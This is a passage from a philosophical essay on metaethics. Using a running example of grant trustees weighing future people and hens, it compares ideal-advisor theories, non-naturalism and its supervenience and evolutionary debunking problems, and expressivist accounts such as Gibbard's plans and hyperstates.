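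Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) idealises actual people. A desire counts as rational if it would survive what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The person goes over the facts repeatedly and vividly, and any desires that this extinguishes were irrational. Loeb quotes a shorter gloss, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". A trustee who dislikes hens because one pecked her as a child might lose the dislike after enough clear thought about how seldom hens peck anyone. The desires that survive are the ones it is rational for *her* to have, and someone with a different history might keep different ones.

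Peter Railton's version is about what is good for a particular person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how to arrive at it by repairing simpler theories. The first is that *x* is good for me if and only if I desire *x*. This fails for someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so we might ask what she would desire if she had full information about *x*. But she might not understand the information or know how the alternatives would affect her. We therefore add that she can understand it, has experienced all the lives open to her and reasons well about the means to her ends. This idealised person is very unlike her actual self. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem has little bearing on what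 is good for the labourer.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore defines a person's good by what an improved version of that person would advise. The improved version of a person A, called A+, has full factual information about himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless instrumental rationality (skill at choosing means to his ends). Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, or more generally to seek it, supposing that A+ were in A's actual circumstances. In Railton's summary, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

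Railton's example of Lonnie, a traveller, shows why A+ has to be an adviser and not a model to imitate. Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. He can also want Lonnie to find out about the dehydration, but he wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, it would absurdly follow that finding out about the dehydration is no part of Lonnie's good.

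Asking for advice creates its own difficulty because, as Shemmer points out, the adviser needs some standard for turning his own desires into desires for someone else. If an adviser wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we should not conclude that hard work is good for the actual self. More likely the adviser has a perverse wish to see him suffer. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory was trying to define. Railton may have an answer in the requirement that A+ imagine *himself* in A's place. This relies on ordinary self-concern rather than benevolence, since people who expect to be thirsty generally want to have water. But Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with his own, much improved, situation.

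In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) holds that, roughly, something of the right sort to be a value is one just in case we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when one has imagined the thing as fully as possible. "We" refers to the speaker and people relevantly like her, rather than to one person, so values can differ from one population to another.

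Lewis's paper first appeared in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), to which Michael Smith, Lewis and Johnston each contributed a theory of this type. Smith developed his in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he holds that an act is right if it is of a kind that all fully rational people would want done in the circumstances, including by their less rational actual selves. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent as she can by looking for general principles that would justify the particular things she wants. Smith thinks everyone who did this would converge on the same desires. If they would not, then on his analysis nothing is right or wrong. He had already allowed in 1989 that someone could accept a dispositional theory and be an error theorist. "Rational" is a normative word, and Smith does not claim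 to have defined it in descriptive terms, so his theory would need more work before it counted as a descriptive account.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a collective version of this view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

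The five philosophical versions would send the trustees looking for rather different things:

| Account | What the trustees would need to know |
|---|---|
| Firth | Whether an impartial observer who had pictured every patient, flood and hen would react more favourably to B or to C |
| Brandt | Which of their own preferences among the grants would survive repeated exposure to the facts |
| Railton | What each person affected would want for himself or herself if fully informed |
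| Lewis | Which grant people like them would want to want, having fully imagined all three |
| Smith | Which grant every fully rational person would want the fund to choose |

Railton's answer is not enough to rank the grants. Someone who knew what was good for each patient and each future resident would still have to weigh one against another, and *f* is that weight. Later in the same article, Railton gives an account of moral rightness in which everyone's interests count equally. This more or less sets *f* at 1, but that value does not come from the advice of A+. Railton's answer is also hard to apply to the hens, since a hen with unlimited cognitive powers and full information would hardly be a hen.

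### The case for the view

Anyone who ties a person's good to her desires has to allow for mistakes. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also imagines someone who would love pineapple but has no desire to taste it. In both cases, the person's good matches what they would want if they were informed, rather than what they actually want.

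Railton adds that facts about a person's good explain what happens to him. Another traveller, Tad, is as dehydrated as Lonnie, but he wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Tad does better because his wants match his interests. Believing that they match is not enough, because Lonnie could convince himself that he needed milk and feel no better after drinking it. People can learn from such disappointments, so something other than their opinions about their own good makes those opinions right or wrong.

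The view also explains why people care about their own good. Someone who wonders whether a thing she wants is really good for her is usually worried that she knows too little about it, or that a few striking features have carried her away. Learning that she would still want it if she were fully informed would ease the worry, while learning that she would then want herself not to want it would make the worry worse. Railton thinks people are made so that they would feel this second discovery as counting against acting on the desire, though he does not claim that reason or logic requires her to change her mind. He says a supposed good would be "intolerably alienating" if it could never engage a person, however much she learned.

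Smith wants a similar link for moral judgement. Smith and colleagues open their symposium with his puzzle about three claims that each look plausible: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motive to act on it, and motives require desires. Yet believing that the world is a certain way does not seem to bring any desire with it, so it seems that one of the three claims must be false. Expressivists reject the first. Smith thinks a dispositional theory can keep them all. If judging that the fund ought to choose C amounts to believing that one would want it to under ideal conditions, then a trustee who makes the judgement but has no desire for the fund to choose C is failing by her own standards. Smith allows that depression or exhaustion can leave people unmotivated by what they judge best, so he concludes only that the trustee is either motivated or irrational.

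Philippa Foot points out that someone can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person and still not care, and she suggests that morality might be the same. Railton thinks it is. His example is Hume's "sensible knave", who understands what justice is, agrees that his conduct is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" On Railton's theory, a person's own good is tied to what motivates her, but whether she cares about anyone else's is contingent. Smith's tighter link depends on all fully rational people wanting the same things, and the knave is a reason to doubt that they would.

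The view's main attraction for someone seeking a descriptive account is probably that it needs no special moral facts. What Lonnie would want if he knew more depends on his constitution, his circumstances and the effects of milk. This is no stranger than sugar tasting sweet, which also consists in how a certain kind of creature responds to a certain kind of thing. Railton grants that it would be intolerably odd for people to interact causally with moral facts of a wholly separate kind. But if goodness consists of facts like those about Lonnie, people can learn about it by trial and error. The view also explains supervenience, since what anyone would prefer under *C* is a descriptive matter.

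### Enoch's watch

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what justifies these philosophers in appealing to improved conditions. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a slow watch could not be wrong, and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, if the trustees' preferences make one grant better than another, it is unclear why they should improve their preferences first.

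As Sobel sets it out, this leads to a dilemma. Letting actual desires settle what is good has an obvious rationale but gets far too many cases wrong. Idealising gives more plausible verdicts, but philosophers can justify improving the person only by assuming that there is already a right answer for her to reach. In that case, her improved desires detect what is good rather than determine it.

Enoch considers other rationales for idealising. One is that idealised theories give plausible verdicts. He grants for the sake of argument that the verdicts are right, but replies that many theories could give the same ones, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another rationale, from Lewis, is that idealising copies what people already do. Someone who is unsure whether city life would suit her tries to imagine it fully, and trusts her reaction more once she has. Enoch thinks the best explanation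 of this practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of them, and expect full imagination to help them find those values.

A philosopher could say that this belief *is* false, that the ordinary notion of value is confused, and that we should replace it with one similar enough to serve most of the same purposes. She could then appeal to existing practice as a reason for idealising, and Enoch concedes that she is in a stronger position. Sobel observes that this is a large exception, because many prominent defenders of idealisation, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

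### Sobel's reply

Sobel's main answer is that information reveals something independent of our desires, namely what the options are like. Suppose we want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a lingering taste doesn't always spoil the same one. We could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer it towards a preferred result. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of the ice cream, and we can take them all without assuming that one flavour is really her favourite regardless of how she responds to it.

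Sobel thinks the same is true of larger choices. Idealisation tracks facts about what it would be like to live in one way or another, and these are not evaluative. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick described a person with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of attaining what she desires. Without such a forecast, she in a sense desires what she falsely imagines the option to be, rather than the option as it is. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, which she cannot have. So someone who thinks that desires determine a person's good has a reason, within her own view, to favour desires for options as they really are.

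Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural place for such a philosopher to start. Enoch thinks they are, because only actual desires connect a person's good with the person as she is. But visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires she would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to her. Sobel also finds it implausible that anyone idealises in order to guarantee certain results, since the results of idealising are so difficult to know.

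Enoch rejected this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and again objected that defenders of such theories privilege some of our responses over others. But Sobel seems to have the stronger argument about information on the options. Unlike a watch reading, a desire has an object, and it can rest on false beliefs about that object even if nothing is good independently of desire.

A critic could still say that some of these cases need no idealised desires. Lonnie wanted to feel better all along, and the information only corrects his choice of means. Donald Hubin defends a theory like this, in which the only things that count are people's actual *intrinsic* desires (desires for things for their own sake) and the facts about how to satisfy them. Enoch says that Hubin needs a reason for counting only intrinsic desires, just as Railton needs a reason for idealising.

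Sobel's reply supports less than most versions of the view require, partly because information does not always improve our desires. Suppose a trustee watches an operation at the clinic in full detail and is so revolted that she no longer wants to fund it. She is responding to what surgery is really like, but most people would attribute her change of mind to squeamishness. Sobel could say that she is thinking of the incision and forgetting the years of health that follow. But someone who fully grasped both might still be revolted. To discount her reaction, we would need a standard for which responses to the facts count, and more facts would not give us one.

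Information is also only one of the ideal conditions. Firth's observer is impartial and Smith's rational agents have coherent desires, but neither impartiality nor coherence gives anyone a better picture of the options. Sobel himself says that his rationale supports an idealisation only to the extent that it can promise an accurate forecast. His defence concerns theories of well-being, though he thinks it extends to theories of reasons for action. Dale Dorsey makes a related complaint that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be.

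The grant case shows how much this leaves unsettled. By stipulation, the trustees know all the relevant facts. Suppose each of them also lives for a while as a patient, as a resident behind the flood barrier and as a hen. The first trustee might well then give the hens more weight. But if the three still disagree about how much a future year counts, no better forecast is available, and anyone who wants to settle the matter by appealing to impartiality needs a separate argument for it.

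In a 1996 paper, Connie Rosati offered one possible argument, which lets a person's own attitudes select the conditions. On her theory, a person's good depends on what she would want in circumstances that she herself regards as authoritative when sober and aware. Sobel thinks this theory does better than Enoch's at keeping people's good from being alien to them. It gives a trustee who sees her partiality to living people as a bias a reason to listen to an impartial version of herself, but gives no such reason to a trustee who sees it as loyalty. The two trustees would get different conditions, and perhaps different values of *f*.

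Railton's position is unusual, because he denies that the adviser's wants make anything good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body, tastes and surroundings that would lead Lonnie-Plus to recommend them. Railton compares the adviser to someone who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The judgement is right because of the uranium's physical properties, which don't depend on the judgement. Railton can therefore say that a better-informed adviser is better at detecting the relevant facts, much as a better watch is better at tracking the time. But a version of Enoch's question then arises about the facts that the adviser detects. There are countless facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings, and all that distinguishes the ones that constitute his good is that they would move Lonnie-Plus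 to want something for him.

For the impartial versions, Enoch's concession may be more useful than Sobel's reply. A follower of Firth could stop claiming that the observer's reactions are what people have always meant by "better", and instead recommend them as a replacement because people need a shared standard for settling disputes. That is reasonable, but other replacements might serve nearly as well, and someone who preferred a more partial one would not be making a factual mistake. The trustees would have to choose a notion of "better" before they could apply it to the grants. Non-naturalists avoid this problem because they think there is already a right answer about the grants, and that the trustees need information and impartiality to find it, as a watch needs a charged battery to show the right time.

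## The view that moral facts are of their own kind

Non-naturalists think that once the trustees have described each grant completely, there is a further fact about which is best. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, adds that on the classical version of the view, ethical properties are neither reducible to nor continuous with properties of another type. This also rules out reducing goodness to something supernatural. Moore thought that someone who says goodness consists in being commanded by God makes the same mistake as someone who says it is pleasure.

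Suikkanen illustrates the view with a creation story. God makes every object, gives it all its natural properties (including what people and animals feel) and then rests. If naturalists are right, the moral facts are already in place, but if non-naturalists are right, God still has to add the moral properties, along with laws that attach them to the natural ones.

Defenders of the view often have something more ordinary in mind than the story suggests. In *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, McNaughton and Rawling give the example of someone who would enjoy walking in the hills. It is a descriptive fact that she would enjoy it. It is a further fact that her enjoyment gives her a *reason* to go, and only this second fact is normative, meaning that it concerns what there is reason to do, want or believe. Similarly, the suffering of the 10,000 hens is a descriptive fact.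 A non-naturalist adds that their suffering counts to a certain degree in favour of grant C.

### The open question argument

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore considers the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. (Lewis later built his theory of value from the same materials.) Suppose that we do desire to desire some thing A. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and Moore finds this as intelligible as asking whether A is good. If the definition were correct, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind. Moore thought that every other definition would fail in a similar way. The general argument is:

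1. Take any descriptive phrase *N* that someone offers as the meaning of "good".
2. If "good" meant *N*, then "This is *N*, but is it good?" would not be an open question for anyone who understood the words, just as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is not.
3. Whatever *N* is, the question is open.
4. So "good" does not mean *N*.
5. So goodness is not the property that *N* ascribes.

Moore saw no gap between the last two steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or thought that whatever was true of one was true of the other.

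A naturalist who thinks that "good" means *N* will deny premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a weaker version that doesn't beg the question against her: the question *seems* open to competent speakers, and the best explanation is that it is open. But there are two standard alternative explanations for why it seems open.

The first objection is to the step from 4 to 5. If "good" works like "water", as Boyd thinks, a competent speaker can wonder whether pleasant things are good even if goodness is pleasantness, just as people who knew no chemistry could wonder whether H₂O was water. Moore may have shown something about the meaning of "good", but nothing about the property of goodness follows from that.

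Jackson's reply attacks premise 2. People can sensibly doubt the result of a long addition, so they can also doubt the result of a long analysis of "right", even if the analysis is correct. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, supplies an example:

145 = 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17

The equation is true, but few people can see that at a glance. Hatzimoysis thinks the analogy is deeply flawed. Everyone agrees that both sides of the equation refer to numbers, but philosophers disagree about whether moral and natural properties are of one kind, and even about whether "right" refers to a property at all. He also thinks that if the analysis were part of the meaning of "right", people with mistaken moral views would be misusing words. But someone who says that rightness is protecting one's friends and harming one's enemies seems to be saying something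 meaningful but wrong.

These objections show that the analogy is no reason to *believe* that goodness is descriptive. They don't rescue premise 2, though, because Jackson only needs an example of two equivalent expressions that competent people can't tell are equivalent. The charge about misusing words also looks weak, since a child who thinks that the sum above comes to 144 has made a mistake without misunderstanding the numeral "9".

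The open question argument is effective against short, obvious definitions of "good", but not against naturalism in general. It was never much of a threat to naturalists who think goodness is a natural property that can't be reduced to others. Expressivists have also used the argument, since they can explain, without appealing to moral properties, why the question seems open.

### Parfit's objections and the "just too different" intuition

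Derek Parfit accepted that an identity could be true without being obvious. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued on other grounds that moral properties are not identical to natural properties.

His triviality objection is easiest to follow with the formula for the grants. Suppose the third trustee says:

(a) The outcome with the highest score on the formula, with *f* = 1 and *h* = 0.02, is the best outcome.

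This is a substantive claim, which the other two trustees reject. Now suppose that a naturalist adds:

(b) Being the best outcome is the same property as having the highest score on that formula.

If (b) were true, the fact stated by (a) would be that the outcome with the highest score has the highest score, which nobody disputes. Parfit concludes that (b) can't be true if (a) is as substantive as it looks. Moore had similarly argued that people who call pleasure good cannot merely mean that pleasure is pleasure.

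Parfit argues that "Water is H₂O" is informative, and so not trivial by the same reasoning, because it brings in a further property. People learn from it that the stuff that falls as rain and quenches thirst has a certain molecular structure. A naturalist who wants (a) to be informative in the same way must therefore say which further property the word "best" brings in. If that property is normative, she is left with a normative property that she has not yet identified with anything natural. If it is descriptive, such as being what people would favour after full reflection, then (a) is a claim about people's reactions, and Parfit would say that the trustees were not arguing about that.

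A moral functionalist would accept the second option. On her theory, the role that "best" plays in people's mature moral opinions is all that the word adds. To reject this, Parfit needs his normativity objection, according to which normative facts differ so deeply from natural ones that no natural fact could be normative. The trustees might learn that C scores highest, or that they would choose it under ideal conditions. Parfit thinks they would then know something about C, or about themselves, but would not yet know that they had reason to choose it. So the triviality objection seems to add little against a functionalist who isn't already persuaded by the normativity objection.

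The underlying intuition, in Enoch's words, is that the normative and the natural are "just too different". Parfit compares them to rivers and sonnets, since people need no argument to see that a river could not be a sonnet. As McPherson points out, people don't react this way to every property with a complicated physical basis. A vending machine could be made of steel, plastic or mud brick, but nobody thinks being a vending machine is too different from being an arrangement of parts.

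The intuition is evidence, but it is hard to know how strong it is. Ralph Wedgwood, who is usually classed as a non-naturalist, has told McPherson that he doesn't find it persuasive. The intuition also has rival explanations. Deciding what to do is very different from describing the world, and someone could mistake this difference between two kinds of thinking for a difference between two kinds of fact.

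McNaughton and Rawling offer an argument that relies less on a direct impression of difference. In their example, Anne has reason to read to Betty because the reading would please them both. They think that if one property holds because of another, the two are distinct, even if they occur together in every possible world. But people also say that something is water because it is H₂O, without referring to two properties. A naturalist can read the "because" in Anne's case the same way.

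### What makes things good and what goodness is

Even if all these arguments succeeded, none of them would show that the trustees lack a descriptive formula that gets every comparison right. Suppose that the following moral law is true:

Necessarily, one outcome is better than another if and only if it scores higher on present years + future years + 0.02 × hens relieved, and it is better because it scores higher.

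A non-naturalist can accept this law in full. On her view, *f* could be exactly 1 and *h* exactly 0.02, with no exceptions or vagueness, and C would beat B by 200 to 150. She denies only that the formula is an account of what being better *is*. Newton's law of gravitation similarly gives the force between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, but nobody concludes that a force is made of masses and distances.

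McNaughton and Rawling adopt Parfit's earlier distinction between three ways of understanding such a match. An analytic naturalist would say that the claim about which outcome is better and the claim about scores mean the same thing. A synthetic naturalist would say that they differ in meaning but state the same fact, and a non-naturalist would say that they state two separate facts. Board members of the fund who held these different views could still agree on every grant.

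The dispute between naturalists and non-naturalists is much less relevant to the search for a complete account than it first appears. Non-naturalists deny that goodness is whatever regulates people's use of "good", or that it is fixed by what people would want. On their view, then, linguistics and psychology could not establish *f* without some moral premise, so they have to compare cases and principles and judge which values of *f* and *h* are most plausible. But naturalists who hope to get the weights from mature folk morality expect people to do much the same.

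Non-naturalism also does not guarantee that a simple law exists. McNaughton and Rawling appeal to fundamental principles only on behalf of non-particularists. Dancy, a non-naturalist and a particularist, would not expect a formula with two fixed weights to fit every case.

### Why the moral facts never vary alone

The laws that allow a non-naturalist to accept a complete account also create her most serious metaphysical problem. McPherson asks us to imagine a world exactly like ours except that in it the Rwandan genocide was wonderful. The same people died in the same way and for the same reasons, and only the ethical facts differ. This seems impossible, and so do similar differences in much more ordinary matters, such as keeping a promise. McPherson doubts that non-naturalists can explain why. His argument has three premises:

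1. No two possible worlds differ ethically without differing in some other respect.
2. A non-naturalist has to treat this as a *brute* necessary connection, meaning one with no explanation, between properties of quite different kinds.
3. Being committed to such connections counts significantly against a view.

Premise 3 is a more cautious version of a principle associated with Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. McPherson allows that a view could have enough other merits to outweigh this disadvantage.

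Most replies try to supply the missing explanation. McNaughton and Rawling appeal to fundamental moral laws. If these laws determine what is a reason for what, and are the same in every possible world, then two worlds that match descriptively must match normatively. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the laws themselves are the same in every world. Someone who wondered why hens' suffering could not have been neutral will also wonder why the law about hens could not have been different.

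Other philosophers say that supervenience is part of what moral words mean. McPherson replies that defining a word cannot create a necessary connection. If he introduced the word "kats" to refer to cats and stipulated that "All kats wear hats" is true by definition, many cats would still not wear hats. Similarly, even if the word "good" could refer only to a property that depends on descriptive ones, we would still need to know how a non-natural property could meet that condition.

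A third reply appeals to the essence of moral properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2024) hold that this essence explains why every instance of a moral property is fully grounded in non-normative properties (it holds wholly in virtue of them). McPherson had already raised a difficulty for simpler theories of this kind, which he calls "bruteness revenge". If the essence of goodness includes a link to certain descriptive properties, we have to ask why it combines something non-natural with just those properties. The newer theory may have a better answer, but the question applies to it too.

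Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen take the more radical approach of rejecting premise 1. They think that moral laws hold with their own kind of necessity, which is weaker than the strictest kind. They compare moral laws to physical ones. Nothing can travel faster than light, but there seems to be no contradiction in a universe with different laws in which something does. Likewise, *h* could not be zero given the actual moral laws, but there is a possible world, in the widest sense of "possible", that matches ours descriptively and in which hens' suffering doesn't matter. There is then no strict necessity for the non-naturalist to explain.

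This reply is coherent, and it creates no problem for the trustees, since they only need the laws that hold in the actual world. But it implies that the genocide could have been wonderful. Fine and Rosen can explain why this *seems* impossible, because people hold their moral principles fixed when they imagine other worlds. Many philosophers will still be more confident that the genocide could not have been wonderful than that non-naturalism is true.

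The remaining option is to accept the brute connection and argue about how much it matters. Russ Shafer-Landau points out that every explanation stops somewhere. The most basic laws of physics have no further explanation, and this is not considered a flaw in physics. McPherson answers that those laws are not usually thought to hold in every possible world, and that ethics has a rival view, naturalism, which leaves nothing to explain. Abstract mathematical objects are probably a better precedent, if they exist, since the truths about them would be necessary and perhaps brute. But mathematics has a record of success and agreement that might justify accepting brute necessary truths, and ethics has no such record.

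### How evolved creatures could know the moral facts

Gilbert Harman contrasted moral beliefs with a physicist's belief that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber. The physicist believes this partly because a proton has passed through, but upbringing and psychology seem to explain moral beliefs without appeal to moral facts. The problem is worse if non-natural properties have no causal powers, as many non-naturalists think, because moral facts then could not influence moral beliefs at all. If the beliefs matched the facts anyway, it would look like what Matt Bedke calls a "cosmic coincidence".

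Enoch replies that people need to believe in normative facts to deliberate, and that this justifies the belief just as much as explanatory usefulness would. But a trustee who accepted this would know only that *some* values of *f* and *h* were correct, and would still need a reason to trust her judgement about which ones.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, gives the best-known version of the challenge. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive and look after their children, because creatures who felt otherwise left fewer descendants. Someone who believes in evaluative facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes can say one of two things about how this influence relates to those facts.

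The realist can say that natural selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the moral truth. It would then take extraordinary luck for those values to have ended up anywhere near it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

Alternatively, the realist can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect evaluative truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who judged that they ought to feed their children fed them, and the children survived. This explains why the judgement spread, whether or not it was true. Street concludes that evaluative truth depends on our evaluative attitudes, so it is no coincidence that our judgements often match it.

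Some philosophers defend the second option. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail. Others try to do without tracking. T. M. Scanlon thinks claims about reasons can be true by the standards of their own domain, without any special metaphysics to support them. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this avoids Street's original dilemma, but argues that Scanlon's approach runs into another version of it.

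Enoch's reply is probably the most influential on behalf of non-naturalists. He proposes that a third factor, survival, links people's beliefs to the moral facts, although neither influences the other. It works like this:

1. Selection favoured creatures whose value judgements led them to do what helped them to survive and reproduce.
2. Such creatures tend to judge that what promotes survival is good.
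3. Survival is, in fact, at least somewhat good.
4. So their judgements tend to be correct, and careful reasoning can improve them from there.

The obvious objection is that premise 3 is itself a value judgement that selection would have produced whether or not it was true. Enoch can say that every defence of a basic way of forming beliefs has this problem. For example, nobody can check whether eyesight is reliable without relying on observation at some point. That seems a fair reply to someone who demands a proof from neutral premises. But creatures who had evolved to care only about their own kin could argue the same way. They could say that the welfare of kin is the only good, and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. Enoch admits that it is still partly luck that selection favoured what is good.

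A related worry is how the word "good" could refer to a non-natural property at all. Matti Eklund describes communities that use a word to guide their decisions, as we use "good", but whose word refers to a different non-natural property. This closely resembles Moral Twin Earth, so non-naturalists can't assume that the thought experiment is a problem only for their opponents.

Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it gives the trustees limited help. It could explain why they are right that healthy years are good, which none of them doubted, but not why they would be reliable about *f* and *h*. Selection gave people strong feelings about their own children and probably very little feeling for strangers born in five centuries or for hens, so we would expect people to give either a low weight whatever the moral truth was. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued that this favours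 impartiality, because evolution explains partial judgements well and universal concern badly. If they are right, the first trustee has some reason to distrust her *f* of 0.5. But distrusting a low weight doesn't establish the correct one, and the third trustee's 0.02 for hens would still need its own support.

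## The views that moral judgements do not describe, or describe nothing

Naturalists and non-naturalists agree that the trustees are looking for a fact, but disagree about what sort of fact. Expressivists think the trustees are trying to decide what to favour, and could still be trying after learning every fact about the grants. Error theorists think the trustees are looking for a fact that doesn't exist.

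### Describing and deciding

R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) uses strawberries to introduce the expressivist idea. If "good strawberry" meant "strawberry that is sweet, juicy, firm, red and large", then calling such a strawberry good would only be saying that a strawberry with those qualities has them. But people who call it good are commending it *for* having those qualities. Hare concluded that "good" has a descriptive meaning, which comes from the speaker's standard, and a prescriptive meaning, which is to guide choices. The prescriptive meaning is primary because it stays the same when people change their standards.

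Hare also thought that anyone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something is telling herself to do it, and that purely descriptive premises never entail a command. "The barrier will give people not yet born 150 years of healthy life" does not entail "Fund the barrier". A trustee can therefore accept every description of the three grants and still have to decide what to fund.

Allan Gibbard's version uses plans instead of commands. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), Gibbard observes that two people could agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree about whether, as Sidgwick thought, pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant of any natural fact, confused about a concept or bad at logic. Non-naturalists explain such disagreements by appealing to moral facts that people know by intuition. Gibbard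 had already explained them in terms of planning in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On this account, concluding that funding C is the thing to do means deciding to fund C, and judging what somebody else ought to do means planning what to do if one were in her position. Judging that one outcome is better than another is then, roughly, planning to prefer it.

Learning extra moral facts might not remove the need to decide either. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a commentary on Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025), imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both the normative facts and the facts that the inhabitants' similar words describe. She would still have to choose which set of facts to consult when deciding what to do. A non-naturalist can reply that this is another question about what she has reason to do, and that it has a true answer. But the inhabitants could give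 the same reply using their own word for "reason", so she would still have to choose between the two sets.

### Gibbard's argument about complete plans

Gibbard argues that everyone who plans is committed to there being a natural property that makes an act the thing to do. If he is right, a complete account of the good has something to describe even if moral judgements are plans. Schroeter and Schroeter note in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* that he thinks this argument closes the gap between expressivism and realism without using anything an expressivist would reject.

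The argument depends on what Gibbard calls a hyperstate. Morton, in *Gibbard’s Principle of Commitment*, explains this as a consistent extension of a person's present state of mind in which she has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency. Nobody could be in such a state, but we can ask what someone in one would accept:

1. A plan has to tell situations apart by their factual features. "Fund whichever grant is best" gives no guidance until the planner has decided which grant is best.
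2. So a complete plan can't permit an act in one situation and rule it out in another that is factually identical.
3. Take every act that the plan permits, describe it and its circumstances in factual terms, and join the descriptions with "or". The permitted acts all have the resulting property, and no other acts do.
4. Anyone in a hyperstate therefore accepts that some factual property makes acts permissible.
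5. People are already committed to whatever they would accept in every hyperstate that they could reach without changing their minds. (This is the Principle of Commitment.)
6. So everyone is already committed to there being such a property.

Step 3 is much like Jackson's construction of a descriptive equivalent for a moral sentence. But Jackson treats supervenience as a fact about moral properties, while Gibbard derives it from what planning requires.

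The conclusion does not tell anyone *which* property it is. Someone who has decided to spend her holiday in either Rome or Athens is committed to going to a European capital, but not to going to Rome. Similarly, a trustee who hasn't settled on a weight for hens would have some weight in each of her possible hyperstates, but the weight would differ across many of them. A critic could also say that she would have a weight in each hyperstate only because Gibbard defines a hyperstate as one in which nothing is undecided. If her values are under-defined, as Gloor thinks people's values can be, completing them would mean choosing a weight rather than discovering one.

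Still, the argument shows how an expressivist can have a complete account. Suppose the third trustee completes her plan, which is always to prefer the outcome that scores highest with *f* = 1 and *h* = 0.02. She can then sincerely say that having the highest score is what makes an outcome best. Her formula contains no evaluative words and covers every pair of outcomes. It is an account of the good, for her, because it states what she plans to prefer. The first trustee could complete her own plan with *f* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.001 and say the same about a different formula. They would disagree in their plans rather than about any natural fact.

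A complete plan doesn't have to use an exchange rate. It could permit the trustees to fund either A or C, and still permit either if the clinic offered 101 years instead of 100. That would amount to treating the two as incomparable, since if they were exactly equal, the extra year would make the clinic the better choice.

### The problem of degrees

It is harder for an expressivist to explain what it is to be *unsure* which formula is correct. The usual source of this problem is *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (Smith 2009, first published in 2002), though Lars Bergström had raised it in a Swedish textbook in 1990. As *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) sets it out, moral judgements vary in certainty, in the importance they give to things, and in robustness, which is how stable someone's confidence would be if she learned more. Desires, by contrast,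 seem to vary only in strength and stability.

Suppose a trustee is 95% certain that taking the fund's stationery home is slightly wrong, and 50% certain that keeping hens in cages is seriously wrong. If the strength of her disapproval represents her certainty, she must disapprove more strongly of taking the stationery, and nothing is left to represent how wrong she thinks caging hens would be. If the strength of her disapproval instead represents how wrong she thinks each act would be, nothing represents her doubt about the cages.

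Multiplying the two numbers together doesn't help. Being half certain that cages are a wrong of size 100 would then be the same state of mind as being fully certain that they are a wrong of size 50. But only a trustee in the first state has a reason to keep thinking about the question.

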